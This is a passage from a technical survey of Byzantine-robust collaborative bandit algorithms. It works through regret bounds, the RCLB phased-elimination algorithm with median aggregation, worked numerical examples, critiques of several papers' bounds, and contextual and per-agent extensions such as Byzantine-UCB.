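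The two worlds can be further apart when α is larger. At α = 0.45, the gap in the example becomes 0.013 and the regret is at least 67. As α approaches the one-half limit, α/(1 − α) approaches 1, and the Byzantine agents can fake a world that differs from the true one by as much as they like.

### What the proof assumes, and what it leaves open

The lower bound assumes that each agent is Byzantine independently with probability α, whereas the algorithms in the same paper assume that exactly αM agents are Byzantine. These assumptions differ noticeably in a small group. With ten agents and α = 0.2, five or more are Byzantine about 3% of the time under the first assumption. With 1,000 agents, the Byzantine share rarely differs from 20% by more than three percentage points. The discrepancy is not a serious weakness, because the α term matters most in large groups, where the two assumptions are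 nearly equivalent.

The proof also assumes that the server gives all agents the same action in every round. Mitra and colleagues note that all their algorithms do this, and that such policies achieve the best possible rate when no agent is Byzantine. The result might not hold without this assumption, because an honest agent could combine the reports with its own data, which is reliable.

A short extension of the proof closes this loophole when α is well below one half. Even after T pulls of arm B, the total variation distance between an honest agent's reward distributions in the two worlds is only α/(1 − α), or 0.25 in the example. The agent's average number of pulls of arm A can therefore differ between the example's two worlds by at most a quarter of T. At least three-quarters of the lower bound remains, which is a regret of 12 instead of 16. The remaining share shrinks to zero as α approaches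 one half, because the worlds can then differ enough for an agent to distinguish them from its own rewards.

A more important gap between the bounds concerns the number of features, d. Mitra and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order (α + 1/√M)√(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With many agents, this is close to α√(dT), which is √d times the lower bound of α√T. The proof of the lower bound uses only two arms, so it cannot show whether the factor of √d is necessary, and the 2022 paper left this open.

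The answer is unclear. More arms give Byzantine agents more places to hide a false gap. But the agents would have to distort reports about many arms at once, and the reweighted estimator in the previous section works because distortions across many entries are easier to detect. Until the question is settled, the α√(dT) term is a guarantee for that algorithm and may not be the minimum extra regret that Byzantine agents can force on any algorithm.

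### When the gap is fixed

The α√T bound describes the worst case, in which the gap shrinks as the horizon grows. A designer who expects gaps of a certain size needs a different formula. Mitra and colleagues do not state this formula, but it follows from their lemmas. The derivation below assumes K separate arms and α well below one half.

The server drops an arm with gap Δ once its confidence width is below Δ/4. After n pulls per agent, the width that the algorithm uses is of order (α + 1/√M)√(log T/n). It therefore falls below Δ/4 when n is of order

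(α + 1/√M)² log T/Δ².

Each of these pulls costs Δ. The phases grow geometrically, so the earlier ones change the total by only a constant factor. Since (α + 1/√M)² is at most twice α² + 1/M, the regret per agent from each suboptimal arm is of order

(α² + 1/M) log T/Δ,

apart from a small amount for rounding up the number of pulls in each phase.

In the previous section's example with a gap of 0.1, an agent on its own incurs a regret of 160 from pulling the worse arm. When a fifth of the agents may be lying, each agent's regret is 60 in a group of ten and 15 in a group of 100, and it cannot fall below about 4 however large the group is.

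Byzantine agents add less regret when the gap is fixed than in the worst case, because the regret then scales with α² rather than α. Ignoring constants, an agent in a very large group with α = 0.1 has about a hundredth of the regret it would have alone if the gap is fixed, and about a tenth if the gap is the worst possible. The two formulas are consistent. Pulling the worse arm in every round gives a regret of ΔT, so the regret is never more than that. In a very large group, α² log T/Δ equals ΔT when Δ is α√(log T/T), and the regret is then α√(T log T), which is the earlier rate with a logarithmic factor.

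Some regret from α is also unavoidable when the gap is fixed. If the two-world construction runs for only n rounds, the Byzantine agents can hide a gap of at least α/√n. They can therefore hide a gap of Δ for about α²/Δ² rounds, which causes regret of at least α²/(2Δ) in one of the worlds. This lower bound has no log T, and the logarithm in the upper bound comes from a simplification in the algorithm's confidence width. The full error formula for the median has a logarithm only in its chance term. Using it would reduce the regret to order (α² + log T/M)/Δ, so for a fixed gap the part caused by Byzantine agents would not keep growing with the horizon.

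Hu and colleagues give a regret bound for peer networks that appears to conflict with this. Its main term for each suboptimal arm is of order log² T/((1 − 2α)vΔ), where v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood around the agent or any of its neighbours. The other terms also shrink as neighbourhoods grow, so in a fully connected network the whole bound approaches zero as agents are added, and eventually falls below α²/(2Δ). Honest agents in this algorithm choose their arms separately, but the extension above shows that this does not resolve the conflict.

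The most likely source of the conflict is a lemma that bounds the error of the trimmed mean by an amount proportional to 1/√v. Hu and colleagues appear to treat the weights that trimming gives to honest reports as fixed in advance, although these weights depend on the reports themselves. If a fifth of an agent's neighbours are Byzantine and all report very low values, trimming a fifth from each end removes their reports but also the highest quarter of the honest ones. The remaining honest reports are on average about 0.42 standard deviations too low, however many neighbours there are.

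This matters only in very large neighbourhoods. For α = 0.2 and T = 10,000, the two formulas cross at about 7,000 neighbours, ignoring constants. The bound may well be right in smaller networks, but it can't be relied on to show that the effect of Byzantine agents disappears as a network grows. Hu and colleagues also quote an earlier lower bound of order log T/((1 − 2α)vΔ) for each suboptimal arm. This bound holds for sufficiently large T, so it is compatible with extra regret of order α²/Δ, which log T/v eventually outgrows if the network stays the same size.

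### When collaboration pays

The factor α + 1/√M is the ratio of an agent's regret in the group to the regret of order √(dT) it would have alone, so a value of 0.20 means one-fifth of the regret. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and a dash marks combinations with less than one Byzantine agent.

| Byzantine fraction α | M = 10 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 | M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
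| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | – | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | – | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

In the earlier example with d = 10 and T = 100,000, ten Byzantine agents in the group of 100 would raise each honest agent's regret from about 100 to about 200, still far below the 1,000 for an agent learning alone. For a fixed gap, the corresponding factor is roughly the square of the table entry, so 0.20 becomes 0.04.

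Once M exceeds 1/α², which is 100 agents when α = 0.1, adding more agents can at best halve the regret. Reducing the share of Byzantine agents then helps more than adding agents. In a group of 1,000 agents of which 10% are Byzantine, halving that share lowers the factor from 0.13 to 0.08, while adding 9,000 agents with the same Byzantine share lowers it only to 0.11.

Adding agents from a less reliable source can do harm. A group of 100 agents, five of them Byzantine, has a factor of 0.15. If 900 more agents join and 180 of them are Byzantine, the Byzantine fraction rises from 5% to 18.5% and the factor rises to 0.22.

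The relevant α is the limit the designer gives the algorithm, because this sets the confidence width. A server that has 100 agents and allows for 30% of them being Byzantine has a factor of 0.40 even if every agent is honest. If the server allows for too few Byzantine agents, it may eliminate the best arm.

Collaboration usually helps when liars are in the minority, but not always. Every entry in the table is below 1, but the entries omit constant factors. Suppose four of ten agents lie and the server takes the median. The liars can shift the median by about one standard deviation of an honest report, and allowing two standard errors for chance adds about one more standard deviation. An agent that uses only its own average, with the same allowance for chance, also has a margin of two standard deviations, so collaborating doesn't help it. In a very large group, the median reaches this break-even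 point when about 49% of the agents lie.

There is some experimental support at lower values of α. Mitra and colleagues simulated 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, choosing among 50 arms described by five features. The agents had considerably lower regret with the robust algorithm than when they learned alone. The table gives 0.20 for this case.

### When an adversary also chooses the rewards

All these results assume that each arm has a fixed mean reward. As honest agents pull an arm more often, their average rewards for it get closer together, so a Byzantine agent has a narrower range of false values it can report without standing out. If an adversary also chooses the rewards, the honest agents' averages may never agree, and that range may never shrink.

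Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, study this problem for agents that choose a vector of numbers instead of an arm. In each round, every honest agent learns a loss function, which assigns a loss to each possible decision. An adversary may choose these functions. Each honest agent calculates the gradient of its loss at the current shared decision and takes a small step from there in the opposite direction, in which the loss falls fastest. The server uses a robust rule to combine the agents' new positions into the next shared decision. Regret is the total loss of the shared decisions minus that of the best fixed decision in hindsight.

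For many robust rules, including the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, the analysis shows that the distance between the server's result and the honest average is at most C_α times the largest distance of any honest message from that average. The constant C_α depends on the rule and on the fraction α of Byzantine agents. The regret bound includes a term proportional to C_α²σ²T, where σ is the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest average. For the trimmed mean, C_α² is of order α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)², which is zero when there are no Byzantine agents and about 13 times as large at α = 0.4 as at α = 0.2.

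Dong and colleagues show with three agents that regret can grow in proportion to T. One honest agent has the loss ½(w − σ)² in every round, which is lowest at w = σ. The other has the loss ½(w + σ)², which is lowest at w = −σ. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, where it is ½σ². Suppose the shared decision starts at σ. The first honest agent stays there, the second takes a small step towards −σ, and the Byzantine agent copies the first. Two of the three messages are σ, so the median is σ and the decision never moves. The average loss is then σ² per round, so the regret over T rounds is ½σ²T.

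No other rule could avoid linear regret here. The server would receive the same messages if the first and third agents were honest and both preferred σ, and the second were Byzantine. The best decision would then be σ instead of 0. Whatever the server does, its regret is at least σ²T/8 in one of these two cases, even though only a third of the agents are Byzantine.

Regret can be sublinear if the honest agents' losses are independent draws from the same distribution, but the agents must average out the noise before they report. Dong and colleagues give an example in which agents that send steps based only on their latest gradient have linear regret even under this assumption. If each agent instead follows a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, the differences between honest messages gradually shrink, and expected regret falls to order √T, or log T with a suitably shrinking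 step size. Bandit agents similarly reduce noise when they report the average of many pulls. In experiments with 30 agents, five of them Byzantine, momentum made regret sublinear when the honest agents had similar data, but sometimes made it worse when their data differed.

These theorems do not apply directly to bandits. Their agents see gradients, which show how the loss would change if they decided differently, while a bandit agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. The upper bounds also assume smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upwards around it. Because bandit agents have less information, there is little reason to expect them to do better against adversarial rewards. Dong and colleagues note that earlier work on robust bandit algorithms also found linear regret bounds in that setting.

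## Learning through a server with a fixed set of arms

RCLB (robust collaborative phased elimination), an algorithm by Mitra and colleagues, achieves the regret bound of order (α + 1/√M)√(dT) given in the previous section. It uses the median and the wider confidence width, and it carefully chooses which arms to pull.

RCLB applies to linear bandits, in which an arm's mean reward is the inner product of its known d-dimensional feature vector and an unknown vector θ*. A pull returns this mean plus noise, which Mitra and colleagues assume is normal with a standard deviation of 1. θ* and every arm's feature vector have length at most 1.

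The running example in this section has two features, θ* = (0.7, 0.4) and four arms:

- P = (1, 0), with a mean reward of 0.7
- Q = (0, 1), with a mean of 0.4
- R = (0.8, 0.6), with a mean of 0.8, which makes it the best arm
- S = (0.6, −0.8), with a mean of 0.1

An agent that has pulled only P and Q can estimate both entries of θ* and use the estimates to predict the rewards of R and S.

### Choosing which arms to pull

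Some sets of pulls are more informative than others. Suppose an agent gives a share π(a) of its pulls to each arm a and estimates θ* by least squares. After n pulls, its prediction for arm a has variance aᵀV⁻¹a/n, where V is the sum of π(b)bbᵀ over all arms b. A G-optimal design is a choice of shares that minimizes the largest of these variances.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that when the arms span all d dimensions, the smallest achievable value of the largest prediction variance across arms after n pulls is d/n times the noise variance, and that a design using at most d(d + 1)/2 arms achieves it. Predicting every arm's reward to within ε therefore takes order d/ε² pulls, however many arms there are. With 50 arms and five features, this is a tenth of the pulls an agent would need to estimate each arm separately.

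Pulling all arms equally often can be far worse. Suppose 49 arms lie close to (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). Equal shares give the odd arm one pull in 50, so its prediction has a variance of about 50/n. The optimal design gives half the pulls to that arm and half to the others, which lowers the largest variance to about 2/n. Agents that pull all arms equally often would need 25 times as many pulls for the same precision.

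In the running example, one optimal design splits the pulls equally between P and Q. The agents then learn about R, the best arm, without pulling it.

### The algorithm

RCLB takes as input the set of arms, a limit on α and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. It does not need to know T. In phase ℓ, the target precision is ε = 2^−ℓ, and the server and agents do the following:

1. The server computes a design for the surviving arms. An approximate one is enough, and a standard optimisation method quickly finds a design whose largest variance is at most twice the minimum.
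2. For each arm a, the server calculates how many pulls the whole group should make, which is π(a)d log(1/δ_ℓ)/ε². It divides this by M, rounds up and sends the result to every agent. Here δ_ℓ = δ/(10K²ℓ²) is the failure probability allowed for one arm in this phase.
3. Each honest agent makes these pulls, estimates θ* from the rewards and sends its estimate to the server. Byzantine agents may send any vector.
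4. For each surviving arm, the server uses the M estimates to make M predictions of the arm's reward, and takes their median.
5. The server sets the confidence width to γ = √2·C(1 + α√M)ε, where C is the constant in the median's error formula. It drops every arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest median.
6. The next phase starts with the surviving arms and half the value of ε.

Agents use only the current phase's rewards in their estimates. This discards little data, because each phase is about four times as long as the one before, so by the end of a phase the earlier ones make up only about a quarter of the pulls.

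Wang and colleagues describe the single-agent version of this procedure, in which the agent drops arms whose estimates are more than 2ε below the highest. RCLB also divides the pulls among agents, uses the median and widens the threshold.

### Two phases by hand

Suppose five agents face the four arms and agent 5 is Byzantine, so α = 0.2 and 1 + α√M is about 1.45. Mitra and colleagues say only that C must be large enough, so this example uses √2·C = 1. Each median then has about a 98% chance of being within the width in phase 1, whatever agent 5 sends.

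With δ = 0.1, the phase 1 formula gives the group 30 pulls each of P and Q, or six of each per agent. Each entry of an honest agent's estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.41. Agent 5 sends (0, −10) to try to make the server eliminate R.

| Agent | Estimate of θ* | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
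| 3 | (1.1, 0.5) | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0.26 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 5 (Byzantine) | (0, −10) | 0.00 | −10.00 | −6.00 | 8.00 |
| Average | | 0.58 | −1.70 | −0.56 | 1.71 |
| Median | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

A server that used the averages and the ordinary threshold of 2ε = 1 would drop every arm except S, the worst of the four. Each honest agent would then lose 0.7 in every remaining round. The server instead ranks the arms by their medians, which puts R first. Its threshold is 1.45, so it drops no arms yet.

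In phase 2, every agent pulls P and Q 29 times each, and the threshold falls to 0.72. S has a true gap of 0.7, so it may or may not be eliminated, and we assume here that it is kept.

In phase 3, each agent pulls P and Q 123 times each, and the honest estimates are (0.75, 0.30), (0.60, 0.45), (0.70, 0.50) and (0.80, 0.35). Agent 5 tries a subtler lie, (0.9, 0), to make P look better than R. The medians are 0.75 for P, 0.35 for Q, 0.78 for R and 0.20 for S. The threshold is now 0.36, so the server drops Q and S and keeps P and R. R leads P by 0.03, compared with 0.09 using the four honest reports alone. A more extreme lie, such as (100, −1000), would have produced the same four medians.

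P has a gap of only 0.1, so it takes much longer to eliminate. If every median stays within its width, the server drops P by the end of phase 6, in which each agent pulls each of the two remaining arms about 9,000 times.

### Setting the width too narrow or too wide

As in the earlier example with two arms, a server with many agents cannot safely leave out the factor 1 + α√M. Suppose 10,000 agents face the same four arms and 2,000 of them are Byzantine. The group still needs only 141 pulls each of P and Q in phase 2, so each agent pulls each of them once, and an honest prediction for any arm has a standard deviation of 1. If every Byzantine agent sends (100, −1000), the median for P rises by 0.32 to 1.02 and the median for R falls by 0.32 to 0.48. The difference of 0.54 exceeds the ordinary threshold of 0.5, so the server drops R, the best arm. It also drops Q and S, so every honest agent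 pulls P for the rest of the run.

With the factor included, the threshold in phase 2 is 10.5 and R is safe, but the search takes longer. The server is not guaranteed to drop P until phase 10, when each agent pulls each design arm 1,257 times. If all 10,000 agents were known to be honest, the server could use the ordinary width and drop P in phase 6, with five pulls of each arm per agent. An agent working alone would need about 45,000 pulls of each arm in phase 6.

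Setting the width too large increases regret gradually. The width halves from one phase to the next, so doubling it delays each elimination by one phase, which is four times as long as the phase before it. For an arm with a fixed gap, the regret is about four times as high. The worst-case bound only doubles, because the gaps that produce the worst case are so small that each extra pull adds little regret. If the width is so large that the threshold stays above every gap until round T, the server never drops an arm and the agents explore for the whole run.

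### Why the server combines predictions

RCLB takes a separate median of the predicted rewards for each arm, so there may be no single vector that gives all the medians. In phase 1 of the example, the medians for P and Q would imply a reward of 0.58 for R, but the median for R is 0.68.

Robustly estimating θ* first can introduce the extra factor of √d, as the following example shows. Suppose there are 100 features, the agents pull the 100 arms that each have a single feature equal to 1, and the server wants to predict the reward of the arm (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1). Let s be the standard deviation of each entry in an honest estimate. The errors in different entries are independent and largely cancel, so an honest prediction for this arm also has standard deviation s. If a fifth of a large group of agents lie, they can shift the median of the predictions by 0.32s. But if the server takes the median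 of each entry first, the liars can lower all 100 entries by 0.32s, which lowers the prediction by 3.2s, or √d = 10 times as much.

Mitra and colleagues analyse a version of this approach in which the server takes the median of the agents' average rewards for each arm in the design and then runs the regression itself. Their confidence width is larger by a factor of √d, which leads to regret of order (α + 1/√M)d√T. The bound printed in the paper is larger by a further factor of √M, apparently by mistake, since the paper describes the loss as a factor of √d. They were unsure whether a better analysis could remove the extra √d. The example with 100 features suggests that it cannot for the part of the bound due to Byzantine agents, because those agents can produce an error of that size.

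If the server instead estimates θ* with the iteratively reweighted mean, the regret bound is of order (α√log(1/α) + √(d/M))√(dT), so the extra √d affects only the chance term. Even so, with 25 features, 100 agents and α = 0.1, the factor in front of √(dT) is about 0.65, compared with 0.20 for RCLB. The bound is looser because it covers the error of the estimated vector in every direction, while the server only has to predict the rewards of K particular arms. The RCLB bound covers those K predictions one by one, which adds only a factor involving log K.

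### Where the regret bound comes from

The proof first shows that the width γ is large enough to cover the median's error. An honest agent's prediction for any surviving arm is normally distributed around the true mean, and the design keeps its standard deviation below ε√(2M/log(1/δ_ℓ)). Multiplying this by the median's relative error, C(α + √(log(1/δ_ℓ)/M)), gives at most √2·C(1 + α√M)ε, which is γ. Each median is therefore within γ of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ_ℓ. The failure probabilities δ_ℓ shrink fast enough that their sum over all arms and phases is at most δ.

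If no failure occurs, the server keeps the best arm and drops any arm with gap Δ once γ is below Δ/4, as shown earlier. Since γ halves each phase, every arm remaining in phase ℓ has a gap of at most 8γ.

The regret in a phase is at most the number of pulls per agent times the largest surviving gap:

1. Each agent makes about d log(1/δ_ℓ)/(Mε²) pulls, and each costs at most 8γ.
2. Since γ is proportional to (1 + α√M)ε, the phase adds regret of order d(1 + α√M)log(1/δ_ℓ)/(Mε).
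3. This doubles from phase to phase as ε halves, so the last phase, L, determines the order of the total.
4. The last phase has to fit into T rounds. This means that 2^L, which is 1/ε in that phase, is at most √(MT/(d log(1/δ_L))).
5. Substituting this into the formula in step 2 gives regret of order (1/√M + α)√(dT log(KT/δ)).

Rounding up the pull counts adds a smaller term, provided T is at least Md. This condition matters in large groups, where the target may be less than one pull per agent. With 10,000 agents and five features, T must be at least 50,000 for the bound to apply. To bound expected regret, Mitra and colleagues set δ = 1/(MT), so the small chance of permanently losing the best arm adds only a constant to the group's total regret.

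The dependence on T and α matches the lower bound in the previous section. The result also extends to an infinite but fixed set of arms if the server replaces the set with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so log K is of order d and the bound increases by a factor of about √d.

Step 4 also implies that the agents communicate little, because the number of phases is of order log(MT). With 100 agents, 50 arms, five features, 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, RCLB completes at most eight phases. Each agent sends five numbers per phase, so it sends at most 40 in the whole run.

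### Experiments

Mitra and colleagues tested RCLB on simulated data with 50 arms and five features. They drew each feature at random between −1/√5 and 1/√5 and set every entry of θ* to 1/√5. In the main attack, a Byzantine agent subtracts 5 from rewards above 60% of the best arm's mean and adds 5 to the rest. It then calculates its estimate of θ* from the altered rewards as usual.

The experiments compared RCLB with an unprotected version that averages the predictions and uses a width of ε. The unprotected version's regret grew more slowly than T when all agents were honest, but in proportion to T when 10% of them were Byzantine. Under the same attack, RCLB's regret still grew more slowly than T and was close to that of the unprotected version when all agents were honest.

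They then varied the number of agents, M, and the share of Byzantine agents, α. With α fixed at 0.1, regret fell as M rose from 20 to 40, 60 and 80. With 100 agents, regret rose as α went from 0.05 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25, but stayed sublinear. Both trends agree with the factor α + 1/√M. The advantage over learning alone appeared whether the gap between the two best arms was above or below 1/√T. With the smaller gap, regret rose in irregular jumps.

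In another attack, the Byzantine agents choose their messages so that the average of all M estimates is exactly −θ*, which makes the worst arm look best. The unprotected version failed and RCLB did not. This attack is a severe test of averaging but fairly easy for the median to withstand, because with 10 Byzantine agents among 100, each would have to send roughly −19θ*, far outside the range of honest estimates.

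Both attacks treat the best arm and its closest rivals almost alike, because those arms have nearly the same mean. An attacker would do more damage by lowering the reported value of the best arm and raising that of the runner-up, as (100, −1000) does in the example above. The regret bound covers such attacks, but the experiments do not measure how much they increase regret in practice.

### What the algorithm requires

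The server has to be honest, since a compromised one could make every agent pull the worst arm. It also needs a report from every agent before it can finish a phase, so a Byzantine agent could stall the whole group by staying silent. A practical server therefore needs a deadline, after which it can fill in any value for a missing report. The median tolerates these filled-in values as long as late honest agents and Byzantine agents together stay within the limit on α.

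Hu and colleagues remove the need for a server, but they study ordinary arms without shared features. They describe the Byzantine fraction as unknown, but their algorithm needs an upper bound on it.

The noise should be normal, or at least symmetric. In the conference version of their paper, Mitra and colleagues say that slight modifications extend their results to sub-Gaussian noise, which includes any reward with a fixed range. Some modification is necessary. Suppose 10,000 agents, 1,000 of them Byzantine, compare two separate arms that return a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.54 and 0.46, and 0 otherwise. In the early phases, each agent pulls each arm only once. About 4,860 honest agents report 1 for the better arm and 4,140 report 0, so if the Byzantine agents all report 0, the median is 0. For the worse arm, the Byzantine agents report 1 and the median is 1. With √2·C = 1 and δ = 0.1,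 RCLB's threshold falls to 0.69 in phase 5, when each agent still makes only one pull per arm. The server therefore drops the better arm, even though it has allowed for the right number of Byzantine agents. Requiring a minimum number of pulls per agent in each phase would help.

Finally, all agents must share the same θ*. Mitra and colleagues left agents with similar but not identical rewards to future work. Later papers study such differences among honest agents. *Optimal Multitask Linear Regression and Contextual Bandits under Sparse Heterogeneity* (2023) considers agents whose vectors differ in only a few entries. *On the optimal regret of collaborative personalized linear bandits* (2025) shows how long sharing remains useful when each agent has its own vector. If σ measures how much the vectors differ, M agents get the full benefit of collaboration for roughly the first d/(Mσ²) rounds,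 and no improvement in the order of their regret once T exceeds d/σ². With ten features, σ = 0.1 and 100 agents, these limits are about 10 and 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

In a neighbouring field, *Adversarially Robust Multitask Adaptive Control* (2025) combines these differences with Byzantine behaviour. It studies groups of similar physical systems that learn to control themselves while some of them send false information. Its regret bound depends on how far the aggregation rule lets false reports move the result. For the trimmed mean, this effect is of the order of the ratio of adversarial to honest systems, so it is small when few systems are adversarial. For the geometric median, the corresponding factor does not shrink to zero, and adding honest systems may reduce regret by less.

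## Changing contexts, nonlinear rewards and privacy

RCLB relies on arms whose features never change, because it drops arms permanently and has agents pull the same few arms many times. A news site that picks an article for each visitor can do neither, because an article's features describe how well it suits the current visitor. In this setting, called a contextual bandit, each arm gets a new feature vector in every round, but the unknown vector θ* stays the same.

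Suppose θ* is (0.7, 0.4), as in the previous section. For one visitor, article A has features (1, 0) and article B has (0, 1), so A has the higher expected reward, 0.7 against 0.4. For the next visitor, A has (0.3, 0.2) and B has (0.2, 0.9), so B has the higher expected reward, 0.50 against 0.29. A server that had dropped B after the first visitor would lose 0.21 on the second. Regret is now measured against the best arm in each round.

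### A robust algorithm for shared contexts

Mitra and colleagues adapt a single-agent algorithm called SupLinUCB to this problem. They assume that all agents see the same K feature vectors in each round and that Byzantine agents cannot influence them. The server starts every round with all K arms and screens them in up to ln T stages, each more precise than the last. It keeps a separate record of past rounds for each stage. In stage s, the target precision is 2^−s/√M, and the server does the following:

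1. For each agent, it estimates θ* by regularised least squares, using the rewards that the agent reported in the rounds on this stage's record. It uses the M estimates to predict each remaining arm's reward M times, and takes the median.
2. It gives an arm with features x the confidence width (α + 2C√(log(1/δ)/M))√(xᵀA⁻¹x). Here δ is the failure probability allowed for one estimate, and A is the sum of the matrices xxᵀ for the arms pulled in the recorded rounds, plus the identity matrix divided by M. The last factor is an upper limit on the standard deviation of one honest agent's prediction.
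3. If any arm's width exceeds the target, all agents pull that arm and the server adds the round to this stage's record.
4. If every width is at most 1/√(MT), all agents pull the arm with the highest median plus width. The server does not record the round.
5. Otherwise, the server drops the arms whose median plus width is more than twice the target below the highest. It does this for the current round only, and moves on to stage s + 1.

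The separate records keep the noise independent, as the error formula for the median requires. A server that learned from all past rounds would be using rewards that had influenced its own choice of arms. Instead, a round enters a stage's record because an arm's width was too large, and the width depends only on features. Rewards affect which arms reach the stage, but only rewards in other stages' records.

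If every median is within its width of the true value, an arm that reaches stage s has a gap of at most eight times the target. The widths shrink as a record grows, which limits the record's length. For a record of n rounds, n times the target is at most of order (α + 1/√M)√(dn), ignoring logarithms, so each stage adds regret of at most order (α + 1/√M)√(dT). There are about ln T stages, and the rounds in step 4 add at most 2√(T/M) in total. The regret per agent is therefore of order (α + 1/√M)√(dT), the same as for RCLB with fixed arms.

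The algorithm needs far more communication than RCLB, because every agent reports its reward in every round. Over 100,000 rounds, each agent sends 100,000 numbers, compared with at most 40 in the earlier RCLB example. The server also receives the raw rewards, so the algorithm is not federated.

The published width is too narrow for very large groups. RCLB multiplies both α and the chance term by the constant C, but this width multiplies only the chance term by a constant. If a fifth of a large group lies, they can shift the median by 0.32 standard deviations, but the width is only 0.2 plus a term that shrinks to zero as M grows. Multiplying α by C as well would fix this and change the regret only by a constant factor.

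Mitra and colleagues tested the algorithm with much the same set-up and attack as in their main RCLB experiments, but the arms' features changed at random every round. Again, an unprotected version had linear regret, while the robust one had sublinear regret. With 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, they report a clear advantage over learning alone. The theoretical curves they plot do not show this advantage, because the curve for an agent on its own is 3√(dT) and the curve for the group is 17(α + 1/√M)√(dT), which is 3.4√(dT) here.

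### When each agent has its own options

On a recommendation service with many devices, each device has a different user and a different set of items to offer. Jadbabaie and colleagues study this case. In each round, every agent receives its own set of feature vectors, drawn independently from an unknown distribution that all the agents share and that may change over time. An attacker may corrupt an agent in only some rounds.

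Their algorithm, Byzantine-UCB, divides the T rounds into episodes of L rounds:

1. At the start of an episode, the server takes the geometric median of the agents' running totals of xxᵀ, and adds λ times the identity matrix to get a matrix Λ. It also takes the geometric median of their running totals of x times reward, which gives a vector b. It then sends every agent Λ and the estimate θ = Λ⁻¹b.
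2. In each round, an agent picks the option x with the highest value of xᵀθ + β√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), where β sets the size of the confidence width.
3. At the end of the episode, each agent sends the server its two sums for those L rounds, and the server adds them to that agent's totals. If the matrix an agent sends is not symmetric, the server replaces both sums with zeros.

More than half of the agents must be reliable in every round. Choosing L of order √T gives about √T rounds of communication. *Differentially-Private Federated Linear Bandits* (2020) assumes honest agents and lets them decide when to communicate. According to Jadbabaie and colleagues, its communication is of order M log T. Jadbabaie and colleagues use a fixed schedule because an attacked agent could otherwise request an update in every round.

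The regret is of order dT^(3/4) per agent, or dMT^(3/4) for the group. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is only 100.

### Where the exponent 3/4 comes from

After t rounds, an honest agent's totals typically differ from their expected values by an amount of order √t. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that the distance between the geometric median and the honest average is at most C_α = (2 − 2α)/(1 − 2α) times the honest reports' average distance from the honest average. C_α is 2.7 at α = 0.2 and 6 at α = 0.4. The error in the combined totals is therefore also of order √t.

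This error matters little in directions that the agents explore all the time, because the totals there grow in proportion to t. It matters more in directions they have rarely tried. In ordinary least squares, the noise is small in those directions too, because few pulls contribute to it. The bound on the geometric median limits only the overall length of the error, which could lie entirely in a rarely tried direction. The server has to allow for this:

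1. The error in the matrix can be of order √T, so λ must be at least of this order to keep Λ invertible and the widths meaningful.
2. Adding λ to the matrix pulls the estimate towards zero, and β must grow by order √λ to cover this bias.
3. The error in the vector b is also of order √T, and covering it adds order √(T/λ) to β.
4. When λ is of order √T, both additions to β are of order T^(1/4). In the usual single-agent analysis, β grows only logarithmically with T.
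5. The regret is of order β√T, which is T^(3/4).

The value of λ also explains why agents can communicate infrequently. They use an outdated estimate for up to L rounds, and setting λ to at least L accounts for this in the proof. Since λ is already of order √T, episodes can last on the order of √T rounds without changing the order of the regret.

If the server knows a small upper bound on α, it can use the geometric median of means, with three times as many groups as there may be Byzantine agents. With 1,000 agents and α = 0.01, there are 30 groups of 33 or 34 agents, and at most ten groups contain a Byzantine agent. Averaging within groups reduces the error from order √T to order √(αT), so T^(3/4) in the regret bound becomes α^(1/4)T^(3/4) + √T.

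This improvement is modest because of the fourth root. At α = 0.01, the first term is still 32% of T^(3/4), and it falls to the level of √T only when α is 1/T. The recommended episode length is also multiplied by √α, so α = 0.01 requires ten times as many rounds of communication.

### Comparing the two results

The two regret bounds apply to different problems:

| | Mitra and colleagues | Jadbabaie and colleagues |
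|---|---|---|
| Options in a round | The same K feature vectors for all agents | A separate set for each agent, possibly infinite |
| Source of the features | Any sequence that the Byzantine agents cannot influence | Independent draws from a distribution common to all agents |
| Who chooses | The server, for everyone | Each agent |
| Attacks | The same agents are Byzantine throughout | An agent may be under attack in only some rounds |
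| Regret counted for | Honest agents | Every agent, in rounds when it is not under attack |
| Noise | Normal | Sub-Gaussian |
| Length of θ* | At most 1 | At most √d |
| Server needs to know α | Yes | No, except with the median of means |
| Messages | One reward per agent in every round | A matrix and a vector per agent, about √T times |
| Regret per agent | (α + 1/√M)√(dT) | dT^(3/4) |

The attack model matters most, because an agent that is never under attack could learn alone with regret of order d√T, which is better than Jadbabaie and colleagues' bound. An agent that is sometimes under attack may need help from the others. In Jadbabaie and colleagues' example, the only options are 1 and −1, θ* is either 1 or −1, and the attacker reverses the agent's rewards in a random half of the rounds. The agent then can't learn anything about θ* from its own data, so it has to guess and loses an average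 of 1 per round.

The different assumptions do not fully explain the gap between the bounds. Even if all agents face the same options in every round, Jadbabaie and colleagues' analysis still gives T^(3/4), because noise in the rewards affects the vector totals. Mitra and colleagues get a better bound in this case because shared features let the server calculate how noisy an honest prediction is for each arm and then take the median of single numbers. This works less well when each agent has its own options, because the agents' predictions for the same arm differ in precision.

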